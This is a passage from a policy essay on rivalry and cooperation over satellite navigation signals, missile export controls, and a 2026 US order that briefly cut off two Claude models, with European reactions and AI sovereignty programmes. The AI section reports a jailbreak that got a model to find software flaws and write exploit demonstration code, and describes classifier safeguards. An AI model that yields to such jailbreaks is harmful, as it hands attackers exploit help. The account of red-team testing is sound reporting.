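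Hein still had to persuade the Americans. With the Commission's permission, he invited their signal experts to his institute in Munich in 2005 for what he calls a "non-meeting", with no Commission officials present and no minutes. They had set aside a week, but he says the Americans agreed after the first day. The two governments formally adopted the signal in 2006. The small added component lies between about 5 and 7 MHz from the centre, just inside the M-code's humps, so the Americans accepted a little of the kind of overlap they had resisted for years.

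The agreement fixed how the signal's power should be spread but let each side generate the signal differently. It nearly failed because of a dispute over patents. Two British engineers who had worked on the signal filed for patents, naming the British defence secretary as the owner, and a British company began asking receiver makers for royalties. Some manufacturers held off using the new signal until the Commission and the British government settled the dispute years later.

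### Why they could agree

Engineers could measure the harm. The two sides agreed that neither system should weaken the other's signals by more than 0.1 decibels, or about 2%, even in the worst case. Hein notes that a bad antenna can weaken the signal a receiver gets by around 10 decibels, or 90%. The talks were still difficult because the delegations used different mathematical conventions, and at one point their estimates of the same interference differed by up to 0.3 decibels, three times the limit. They resolved the disagreement by checking each other's calculations over several rounds.

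The timing also helped. In 2004 Europe had not yet launched even a test satellite, so it could still change the signals by changing the design. A few years later, the same change might have required replacing satellites or waiting for them to wear out.

Both sides also stood to gain from compatible systems. Users would have more satellites to choose from, and American companies could sell receivers for both systems. The United States and Europe promised to broadcast the difference between their clocks, so that a receiver using both systems would not need a fifth satellite to calculate it. Lewis points out that a single network would have needed fewer satellites and cost both sides less than two compatible systems, but neither was ready to share control.

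Finally, Europe and the United States were allies whose soldiers fought together in NATO operations, so a signal that interfered with the M-code could endanger European troops too. Europe therefore had some reason to move its signal even without American pressure.

### Bargaining power or friendship among engineers?

Lewis explains the deal as a bargain in which the United States accepted Galileo once it could no longer stop the project, and Europe met American concerns about security and trade in return. He doubts that the change in American attitudes went deep, and worries that it may be only tactical.

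Cross (2022), in *Space Security and the Transatlantic Relationship*, gives more credit to engineers and other experts, whose shared belief in peaceful cooperation survived politicians' quarrels. In her account, the Americans changed their minds because the Europeans had the better argument. She cites an earlier study by Giegerich, who argued that technical breakthroughs made the agreement possible and that relations improved once the Americans treated the Europeans as equals.

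The Munich meeting is good evidence for this view, but it took place a year after the treaty. Hein remembers the earlier talks less warmly and writes, "We often left the meetings very frustrated." Cross also describes the engineers as non-state actors, although many of them worked for governments or public agencies. The two explanations are more convincing together than separately, because engineers found signals that both sides could accept, but the Americans had little reason to look for them until they believed that Galileo would be built.

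Europe was an American ally throughout, but for most of that time it had no say over GPS. The United States had turned down a joint system, and in 2000 it merely notified its allies that it would stop degrading civilian signals. By 2004 it had accepted a duty to consult Europe about GPS signals, including the M-code. Relations had not improved, since the two sides had just fallen out badly over the invasion of Iraq. The main change was that Europe had committed money to satellites that could interfere with American ones.

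So Europe seems to have gained a say over a shared risk because it was about to own hardware. The gain was narrow, because most of the agreement was about removing a risk that Galileo itself had created. The United States also kept control over access to GPS, which was Europe's original worry.

The alliance probably made the bargain much easier to strike. The negotiators could share classified criteria because many European governments already had secrecy agreements with Washington, and neither side expected to fight the other. But the rivalry continued, and *GPS & Galileo. Friendly Foes?* (Constantine, 2007), written by a US Air Force officer, still urged the United States to "compel allied militaries to adopt GPS now". Europe soon had its own dispute with China over overlapping signals, and because the two were not allies, that case is the best check on how much the alliance mattered.

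## BeiDou, other national programmes and the rules between them

China was a partner in Galileo before it became a competitor. On 30 October 2003, it signed a cooperation agreement in Beijing with the European Community and its member states. India's foreign minister pledged €300 million the same week, according to Down To Earth's *The stakes just got higher*, but India never made a firm deal. According to Hein, Europe wanted foreign partners because they would share the cost and because a system with wide international backing would be harder to sideline.

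The agreement promised China less than the ceremony suggested. The text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Co-operation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2007), opened research, manufacturing, training and market development to both sides. It left the Public Regulated Service, Galileo's encrypted government signal, to a separate agreement that the two sides never made. It also recognised the "advanced state" of China's satellite navigation, "notably the Beidou programme", so Europe knew that China was building its own system.

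China committed €200 million, with €70 million for development and €130 million for deployment, according to Times Higher Education. Almost all of it was to be spent in China, on ground installations and building a domestic industry. China's cash deposit for its small ownership stake was only €5 million, SpaceNews reported in June 2006. In return, it joined the Galileo Joint Undertaking, the body managing the development phase, and sent three experts to its Brussels office. Chinese firms got contracts, including one for search-and-rescue equipment on the first four satellites.

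The ownership stake was due to expire at the end of 2006, when the Joint Undertaking closed. The body that replaced it would own Galileo and help to oversee the encrypted signal, and European governments did not want China to take part. Europe broke no written promise by keeping China out, but the Chinese had thought they were becoming part-owners. "We were invited, and then we were uninvited", a representative of China's main satellite manufacturer said several years later, in Inside GNSS's *Brussels View*.

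### Would China have built BeiDou anyway?

Chinese scientists and officers had been asking for a national navigation system since the 1980s. *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs* (Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski, 2014) describes early resistance much like the opposition to Galileo. Some leaders saw no need to replace a free American service, and human spaceflight had priority for funding.

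The first system, BeiDou-1, was a cheap regional one with two main satellites. A ground station sent a signal through both satellites, and the user's terminal replied. The station calculated two distances from the delays, took the user's altitude from a map, and sent the resulting position back to the terminal. This was accurate to about 20 metres, but the station could serve only a limited number of users, and soldiers' terminals had to transmit a radio signal whenever they requested a position. China launched the first two satellites in 2000 and a third in 2003, months before it joined Galileo.

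*China's Alternative to GPS and its Implications for the United States* (Wilson, 2017) dates the start of BeiDou to 1994, before the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 that Chinese officers describe as its origin. Wilson quotes a retired general who said that a sudden GPS disruption during the crisis made the army lose track of missiles it had fired. The general called it "an unforgettable humiliation" and said it convinced China to build a global system. It isn't clear that the United States caused the disruption. If the story is true, it explains the programme's growing ambition better than its origin.

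The best evidence that China would have gone ahead anyway is the likely date of its radio-frequency filing. According to SpaceNews, China launched a satellite into medium Earth orbit in April 2007 to meet a deadline set by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies. Europe had seven years from its own filing to start transmitting. If China had the same period, it filed in about 2000, more than three years before it joined Galileo.

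Exclusion may still have made China hurry. In The Christian Science Monitor's *China asserts itself in GPS turf war* (2009), Eric Hagt, an analyst in Washington, said that Europe's treatment of China "really moved the Chinese schedule ahead". But Chinese officials told Europe about their plans for a global system in the weeks before 9 June 2006, when European ministers began debating whether to bar China from Galileo's new governing body. The officials may have seen the decision coming. They also told the head of the Joint Undertaking that Galileo was commercial and their own system military. No partnership without shared control would have met a military need. The United States had refused to share control of GPS with Europe for much the same reason.

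### What China got from Europe

American critics feared that Galileo would help modernise the Chinese armed forces. A 2013 Reuters investigation, *In satellite tech race, China hitched a ride from Europe*, concluded that it had, and that BeiDou's know-how came from the partnership.

Atomic clocks are the clearest case of European technology in BeiDou, but China did not get them through the partnership. Temex, the Swiss company making Galileo's clocks, agreed to sell China 18 to 20 rubidium clocks. Its chief executive told SpaceNews that they were about three times less accurate than Galileo's rubidium clocks and resembled a model designed in the 1990s for a Russian science satellite. Switzerland, which is outside the European Union, approved the export. Temex could not export Galileo's better hydrogen maser clocks without the consent of ESA, which owned the technology.

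Astrospace's *Il sistema di navigazione BeiDou e le sue radici europee* (2020) finds it plausible that Chinese engineers copied the Swiss clocks. Pollpeter and his colleagues found no evidence of this but could not rule it out. The first satellite of the second generation reportedly carried only Chinese clocks and had timing problems, and later ones used Chinese clocks with Swiss backups. The Temex executive thought China was three or four years from matching his rubidium clocks, so the purchase probably saved China a few years at most. The Chinese experts in Brussels may also have learned something useful about running such a programme, but any such benefit is much harder to trace.

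China pledged €200 million to Galileo, about 3% of what it had spent or planned to spend on its own system, BeiDou. Wilson reports that China spent $2.57 billion on BeiDou from 1994 to 2012 and planned to spend another $6.4 billion to $8 billion by 2020.

BeiDou gave China a working global navigation system, which began worldwide service in 2020. In 2014, when more than 95% of Chinese navigation terminals used GPS, Pollpeter and his colleagues had called BeiDou inferior to it. *China's BeiDou* (Sewall, Vandenberg and Malden, 2023) reports that by 2023 the system had 45 working satellites, more than any other, and provided the most accurate data available in several regions. The World Internet Conference (2025) cites a ranking that puts BeiDou's accuracy first in the world, but the ranking comes from a Chinese government centre and is therefore China's assessment of its own system.

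### The frequency dispute

In spring 2006 China also told Europe that it might put its encrypted signal on the same frequencies as Galileo's. Two years earlier, Europe had agreed to move Galileo's encrypted signal away from the American M-code so that the United States could jam one without the other. Europe now wanted China, in turn, to keep its encrypted signal away from Galileo's.

BeiDou's second-generation signals in this band ran from 12.3 to 16.4 megahertz (MHz) below the centre. The lower hump of Galileo's encrypted signal runs from 12.8 to 17.9 MHz below it, so about 70% of that hump overlapped with the Chinese signals. European forces therefore could not jam BeiDou there without also jamming their own signal.

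The overlap also worried the companies bidding to run Galileo, because it made the encrypted signal less attractive to governments. The companies expected about a fifth of their revenue to come from governments using that signal, and they needed €600 million a year to repay their loans. On those figures, about €120 million a year depended on the encrypted service.

Hagt wondered whether the overlap was payback for China's exclusion, and some European officials suspected a ploy to gain access to the encrypted signal. SpaceNews traced the tactic to France, which had wanted Galileo's encrypted signal to overlap the M-code. An overlap protects the party that expects to be jammed, so China had a military reason to want one whatever it felt about Galileo. If China's filing of about 2000 already covered these frequencies, as seems likely, resentment can't explain why it chose them, though it may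 help to explain why it wouldn't move to others.

ITU rules give priority to earlier claims, and on that basis Europe had a stronger case than China. Europe's filing was probably older, and Hein writes that Europe's first test satellite began transmitting on 12 January 2006, fifteen months before China's launch. This counts against the common account that China won the frequencies because the rules favour whoever uses them first.

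Priority under ITU rules did not help Europe, because it only protects against interference. The ITU defines harmful interference as signals that endanger a navigation service or seriously degrade or interrupt other radio services, according to Inside GNSS's *RNSS and the ITU Radio Regulations*. Two coded navigation signals can share a frequency without doing that, and neither Europe nor China claimed otherwise. Europe wanted to keep the ability to jam China's signals in a war, and no ITU rule gives a country that right.

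Galileo's delays also weakened Europe's position in a more practical way. In March 2009 a Chinese official said that two years of talks had made "no concrete progress", partly because Chinese engineers were too busy building the system to negotiate. China planned ten launches in the next 20 months, while Europe was not due to start launching its main batch of satellites until about 2014. SpaceNews reported that by October 2012 China had eleven satellites in orbit and was already providing a service, while Europe had two satellites. Europe could still have moved its signal, because it was ordering satellites in batches, but that would almost certainly have reopened its agreement with the United States.

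At a summit in September 2012 the two sides agreed to discuss the matter within the ITU. An ITU official told SpaceNews that the organisation was happy to provide a forum but had no mandate to settle the dispute. Neither side has announced a deal on the encrypted signals since. China could have moved its encrypted signal when it designed its third generation of satellites, but its published plans gave the signal the pattern BOC(14,2), which overlaps both humps of Galileo's encrypted signal and much of the M-code. European engineers had used the same pattern in their calculations of 2002, before the Americans persuaded them to change.

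China was more willing to cooperate on civilian signals. For its new open signal, it adopted the spectrum that Europe and the United States had agreed on, using a Chinese variant designed to avoid European patents. In 2017 China and the United States jointly stated that their civilian signals work well together. China has signed similar statements with the operators of Galileo and GLONASS, according to PSSI's *China Deploys BeiDou to Project Power and Influence*.

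The alliance between Europe and the United States therefore seems to have mattered a great deal for the encrypted signals and much less for the civilian ones. The comparison with China is imperfect, because Europe had no satellites in orbit when it agreed to move its signals in 2004, while China had several by 2010. But China kept the overlap when it designed a new generation of satellites, so the cost of changing hardware can't be the whole explanation. China also had less reason to move its signals because, unlike Europe, it had no troops relying on the M-code.

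### Russia, India, Japan and Britain

The Soviet Union began launching GLONASS satellites in 1982 to match an American military system, so rivalry explains its origin. Wilson dates global coverage to 1996. The system then deteriorated because Russia couldn't afford to replace satellites that lasted only about three years, and it regained global coverage in 2011. The return of government money explains the timing of this recovery better than fear that the United States would deny Russia access to GPS. GLONASS deteriorated while the United States was degrading the civilian GPS signal, and Russia launched its recovery programme in 2001, after the United States had stopped. Russia's armed forces wanted their own system throughout.

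India is usually said to have built its regional system, NavIC, because the United States refused its request for GPS data during the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan. The civilian signal was open to anyone with a receiver, so any refusal must have concerned something better, probably military-grade accuracy. Imitation and prestige may also have contributed, since India approved the project in 2006, when China and Europe were both building systems. NavIC has protected India poorly. Several satellites had clock failures, many in clocks from the Swiss company that had supplied Galileo and BeiDou. By 2025 only about four satellites could still provide positions, and a receiver needs at least four for a fix.

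Japan built its Quasi-Zenith system mainly to improve GPS. The satellites' orbits keep one almost overhead, where tall buildings and mountains do not block its signal. They broadcast signals that GPS receivers can use, and the United States helped make the two systems compatible. Japan later decided to expand from four satellites to seven, which would let the system find positions without GPS. None of the three causes fits the original project well, though the expansion looks like insurance against losing GPS for any reason.

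Britain came closest to Europe's original position, but the supplier it worried about was the European Union. Britain had helped design and pay for Galileo, and its companies had built important parts of the satellites. After it voted to leave, the remaining members applied a rule Britain had supported, that only member states could take part in the secure side of the programme. In June 2018, ESA's governing council agreed to go ahead with contracts that British companies could not bid for. The British government called this "completely unacceptable", according to *UK says shut out of EU's Galileo sat-nav contracts* (2018).

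The EU was willing to negotiate British use of the encrypted signal, as it might with other non-member countries. Britain replied that its armed forces could not rely on a system whose security it had no part in designing. It spent up to £92 million studying a satellite constellation of its own, which it expected to cost £3 billion to £5 billion, and dropped the plan in September 2020. It now intends to build a cheaper backup from atomic clocks, fibre-optic cables and ground-based radio transmitters, according to *Lost signals*.

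So being denied access was a direct cause of Britain's plan, but it was not enough to get the satellites built. Britain could still use the American military signal and Galileo's open signal, which is available to everyone. A national system would have protected Britain only if it lost both, and ministers would not pay billions for that protection.

### The International Committee on GNSS

Every new navigation system has to be compatible with the existing ones. The ITU leaves most of this to the countries concerned, and *Resolution 610 (Rev. WRC-19)* tells operators to take "all practicable steps" to resolve compatibility problems bilaterally. Two systems need one bilateral agreement, four need six, and six need fifteen. The number of countries that had filed plans for navigation satellites rose from 12 in 2007 to 26 in 2018, according to ITU slides, though many of those satellites will never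 be built.

The agreements can also conflict. In 2010 the European Union asked what should happen if system A has agreements with B and C, but B and C cannot agree with each other on terms compatible with those agreements. The example closely resembled Europe's own situation, since it was caught between its agreement with the United States and its dispute with China.

The Union put this question to the International Committee on GNSS (global navigation satellite systems). Countries operating navigation systems and other interested states set up the committee in 2005 under the United Nations. The United States, Russia, the European Union, China, India and Japan all belong to its Providers' Forum. The committee works by consensus and can't assign frequencies. Its recommendations are voluntary, and members face no penalty for ignoring them.

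Within those limits it has been useful. Members share definitions of compatibility and interoperability, and according to Hein they assess interference with the method that European and American engineers developed for their own dispute. Operators have agreed to publish the technical details that manufacturers need to build receivers for their open signals. This is a major reason an ordinary phone can use four systems at once. The agreement was relatively easy to reach because every operator gains when more receivers can use its signal.

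The committee has achieved very little on encrypted signals. According to The Space Review, Europe failed to persuade China to move at the committee's meeting in Pasadena in December 2008. The committee could hardly have produced a different result, because it needs China's consent. As navigation systems spread, countries gained a forum and good technical rules, but no way to settle a conflict between two armed forces.

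### Rockets and missile controls

Restraint is harder with rockets, because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a warhead. In April 1987 the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Italy and West Germany announced the Missile Technology Control Regime. Each member applies shared guidelines through its own export laws. The regime is not a treaty and has no inspectors or penalties of its own.

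The strictest rules cover rockets that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, at least 300 kilometres. Officials have to consider what a rocket could do as well as what its maker advertises. A rocket sold as carrying 300 kilograms for 400 kilometres would still be covered if it could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Any launcher that can put a 500-kilogram satellite into orbit far exceeds this threshold.

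Members are supposed to refuse almost all exports of such rockets and their main parts, and never to export the factories that make them. A member that wants to approve a sale another member has refused is expected to consult that member first. Without that rule, each new producer would make restraint harder, because a customer refused by one country would go to another.

The regime's best-known dispute arose after the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed in 1991 to sell India engines that burned liquid hydrogen, along with the technology to make them. India wanted the engines for the upper stage of a rocket that could launch communications satellites. The United States objected that the sale broke the regime's guidelines, although neither India nor Russia was a member, and in May 1992 it imposed two years of sanctions on Glavkosmos and the Indian space agency.

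India and Russia replied that the engine was useless for missiles. They had a good argument, since liquid hydrogen has to stay below about minus 250 degrees Celsius, so a missile that uses it can't be kept fuelled and ready for months. Indian accounts add that American and European companies had bid for the same contract at higher prices, which made the American objection look commercially motivated. But the Americans had some reason to doubt that civilian and military rockets could be kept separate, because India's Agni missile, first tested in 1989, used the first stage of a satellite launcher.

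Russia gave way in 1993. It sold India finished engines but withheld the technology, and it promised to follow the guidelines. Russia accepted the controls because the United States gave it access to the commercial launch market and a place in the International Space Station project in return. India built its own hydrogen engine, which first flew successfully in January 2014. The controls probably delayed India by years but did not stop it.

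Building Ariane may have made European states partners in this restraint. France, at least, was too important a supplier to leave out of the control regime. In the 1970s, before the regime existed, the French maker of Ariane's Viking engine had shared the engine's technology with India, largely in exchange for work by Indian engineers.

But the list of founders doesn't fit the idea very well. Canada had never built a satellite launcher, and Britain had given up its own in 1971. The Soviet Union and China had launchers but were not founders. The seven founders were the members of the G7, the American-led group of rich democracies, and they got their seats because they belonged to it. All seven also had industries that could supply useful parts, so they had something to restrain.

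In the 1980s European companies also helped Argentina, Egypt and Iraq to develop the Condor II missile, which American pressure later helped to stop. More producers meant more possible leaks, and the regime gave governments a reason and a method to prevent them. Russia joined in 1995. India joined in 2016, when it already had its own launchers and long-range missiles. China applied in 2004, but the existing members doubted its export controls and did not admit it. It is still not a member, although it has one of the largest rocket industries in the world.

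## The American order that cut off two Claude models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed, and only a small group of organisations could use it, mainly to find and fix flaws in important software. The underlying model was also good at exploiting such flaws. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, therefore checked each request to Fable 5 and passed anything that looked like hacking or dangerous biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said requests were passed on in fewer than 5% of sessions.

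Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The company now needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to France 24's *At the mercy of Silicon Valley?* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its other models running.

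The models came back in stages. On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and the model returned only for them at first. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nearly nineteen days after it went offline. Anthropic was still discussing with the government when to give its foreign partners access to Mythos 5.

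In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Foreign customers regained access to a slightly more restricted product, on terms the US government had settled with Anthropic.

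### Remote access as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The government can send one without first publishing a general rule, and other companies are unaffected. OpenAI could still offer foreigners GPT-5.5, which AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes as comparable to Fable 5.

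The letter cited two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain it.

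Earlier export controls had covered AI chips, and a January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, also covered a model's trained parameters. But Anthropic was not sending parameters abroad, and its foreign customers only sent requests and received answers. The June letter treated this remote use as an export, although the department had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if nobody hands over the underlying technology or source code.

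Mayer Brown doubts that the department had this power. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give it control over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if existing law already did. The letter's scope was also unprecedented, because it used a provision about particular hostile countries to restrict every foreigner. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the government lifted the controls while the case was pending. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend American developers' main products with little warning.

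### How serious was the jailbreak?

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood from officials that it involved a jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anonymous sources told reporters that officials feared a China-linked group might use the technique, but The Next Web treats this as unconfirmed.

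Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed nothing that other models could not do. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers. Anthropic also argued that applying the order's standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set out a clear and fair process.

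Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, did not mention the exploit code. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but at the launch three days earlier the company had disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Even so, anyone with access to the Amazon report could repeat the comparison with other models, and the public evidence suggests that this jailbreak was minor. Anthropic fixed it with a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

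Some observers suspected another motive. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that in February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order cutting off the two models on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

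### Europe's response

The European Commission's spokesman said on 14 June that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Politicians who agree on little else called for European AI, among them Jordan Bardella and Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, instead thought Europe was better off without models that posed such cybersecurity risks.

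The leaders of the G7 countries were due to meet the heads of the main AI companies at Evian that week. Newsday (2026) reported that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, thought it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called the order "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access on and off. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, also asked for access. According to The National (2026), the leaders discussed a scheme to share advanced models with "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies.

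Businesses had more immediate worries. The French bank BNP Paribas had recently announced that it would work with Anthropic on security. The European Games Developer Federation declared that the United States was no longer a reliable digital partner (Steininger, 2026, *EGDF Calls on EU to Take Action*). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their systems for any tool that might send requests to the two models. Some software switches to the newest model automatically, so a company could be using Fable 5 without having chosen it.

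At first, the shutdown mostly strengthened the case for things Europe already wanted to do. Macron promised more money for French AI. France and Germany relaunched a joint forum whose tasks include listing local alternatives to foreign digital services, according to The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From VivaTech 2026* (2026). Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that "rules can change overnight" and pointed to a target of quadrupling the country's AI capacity by 2030, according to *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (Davies, 2026). But Germany was already carrying out that plan, and the Commission had presented its own package on technological sovereignty before the order.

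One of the European Union's first concrete steps afterwards was to move closer to the United States by joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, writes that France dropped its objections after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls on chips. Roberto Viola, the Commission official who went to Washington to sign, asked above all for a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but came home without one.

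### Comparison with GPS and Symphonie

The table compares the order with the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS signals and the dispute over launching the Symphonie satellites.

| | Claude models, 2026 | Selective Availability | Symphonie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent towards allies | Little sign that officials considered them | Allied civilians got the same poor signal as everyone else | To protect Intelsat from European competition |
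| Notice | About 90 minutes | Standing policy that users could plan around | Years of talks |
| Duration | Nearly 19 days | About ten years | About six years from the request to the agreement |
| Substitutes | Several similar models, mostly American | Correction beacons, which still needed GPS | No European rocket, and no Soviet launch before 1976 |
| Who ran the service | A private company | The US government | NASA, a government agency |

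The order's intent most closely resembled that of Selective Availability, another blunt security measure that was not aimed at allies. American officials restricted European governments over Symphonie, by contrast, because those governments might compete.

Foreign users had far less warning in the AI case. Surveyors could buy equipment to correct GPS, and Symphonie's directors had years to look for another rocket. A company that had built Fable 5 into its products learned of the order when those products stopped working. The damage was limited because the model had been available for only three days, so few organisations had probably come to depend on it. A nineteen-day interruption would have done much more harm if hospitals or banks had been using the model for a year.

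The harm was also limited because most users could switch to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 and lose little, but the same government could have cut off those models too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners, at the government's request. Open-weight models were a few months behind, and many of the best were Chinese.

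Anthropic's commercial interest in its customers probably helped foreign users, because the company spent much of June lobbying in Washington. Several news outlets attributed the reversal partly to industry criticism and to fears that foreign rivals would catch up, though the government did not give those reasons.

### Later restrictions

Washington has since controlled access partly through informal requests, which are harder to see and to challenge in court. In late September, the White House directly targeted British testers by asking Anthropic, OpenAI and other large companies to stop giving Britain's AI Security Institute new models to test before release. Officials said American models should be safety-tested in the United States first. The companies reportedly didn't object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. By 12 October the White House had reversed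 its decision, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cites The Telegraph.

The White House also runs a "trusted partner" programme, which gives selected companies the most advanced models before the public gets them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after in corporate America. G7 leaders had discussed a scheme with the same name, but the White House programme gives allied governments no general right of access. According to Reiners, the European Union still had no guarantee of access by October. In November, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that Europeans were resisting American plans to upgrade the US-led AI alliance.

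On 16 October, China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The American order did almost the reverse, stopping foreigners from using a model that never left Anthropic's control. China's draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. A European company that keeps a Chinese open-weight model as a fallback could keep using it, but the model's successor might need Beijing's approval.

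### Can allies rely on access?

Leicht sets out a worst case in which the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and the American executive has become too volatile for trade or mutual dependence to restrain it. Then no access agreement is safe, and a country needs its own frontier model whatever the cost. Leicht still thinks access agreements, backed by some bargaining power, are the best hope, but sees growing evidence for the worst case.

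Reiners thinks the fears are overblown and that the White House reacted hastily to a reported jailbreak, using export controls because it had no other tool. Reiners argues that it could coerce its allies without making America's most profitable companies shut off their services. AI Frontiers predicted on 19 June that access would probably return, partly because the order also barred foreign researchers whom American AI companies needed to develop their next models. Access returned within two weeks.

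European researchers disagreed in much the same way about what to do next, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute did not believe Europe could compete with models like Mythos. He proposed contracts for access, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

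Reiners is probably right about why the June order happened, but this offers foreign customers only limited reassurance, because a hasty domestic decision can cut them off again even if nobody in Washington wishes them harm. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring notice or by exempting named allied users in advance. The Commerce Department can write such exemptions, as it did for American organisations within two weeks in its letter of 26 June.

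The request about British testers is harder to dismiss as an accident. Britain recovered its access quickly, and the institute's testing expertise may have given it some bargaining power. But Woodward and Rogoyski are right to want a domestic fallback as well as negotiated access, because an agreement protects well against carelessness but much less against a government that has decided to deny access.

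The United States eventually made part of its GPS promise credible by buying satellites that could not degrade the civilian signal worldwide. Lutnick's letter of 30 June was a much weaker commitment, because another letter could reverse it. It said that a licence was "no longer required" for the two models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The closest equivalent to the GPS commitment would be to let allies run the model on their own computers, but a government that would not let foreigners send questions to Fable 5 is unlikely to agree to that.

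## European and other national frontier AI programmes

European governments were planning a joint AI laboratory well before the American order of June 2026. France, Germany and the European Commission meant to launch it by the end of March 2026, according to *Frontier AI initiative*, a paper by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. They launched it on 2 December as the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with Finland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as the other founding states.

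EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory committed to open science. In *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French president's office announced more than €1 billion for the first phase. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of Lidl's German parent group, have pledged €800 million over five years, presumably as part of that sum. Governments also plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers, equivalent to running about 11,400 of these AI chips day and night. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the governments still need approval for the project's legal body, and the laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

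It is unclear whether EFAI will build frontier models. Telecompaper reports that it will work on them, and CFG quoted an earlier aim to "develop models that push the frontiers of AI". But the Élysée's announcement puts the plans under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models", and large language models are what Anthropic and OpenAI sell today. The announcement promises research that is too slow to pay off for venture capital and needs too much computing for universities. EFAI therefore seems mostly intended to develop whatever comes after large language models. If it fails, Europe will have trained some good researchers but will have no substitute for Claude.

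### The Grand Challenge, the gigafactories and Mistral

The Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge aims to produce a model of the current kind. On 19 June 2026, a week after the American order, the Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn. EUROPA will build an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). EuroHPC JU (2026), the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, said the model should beat the best existing systems on "a range of relevant tasks", a phrase that leaves the choice of tasks open.

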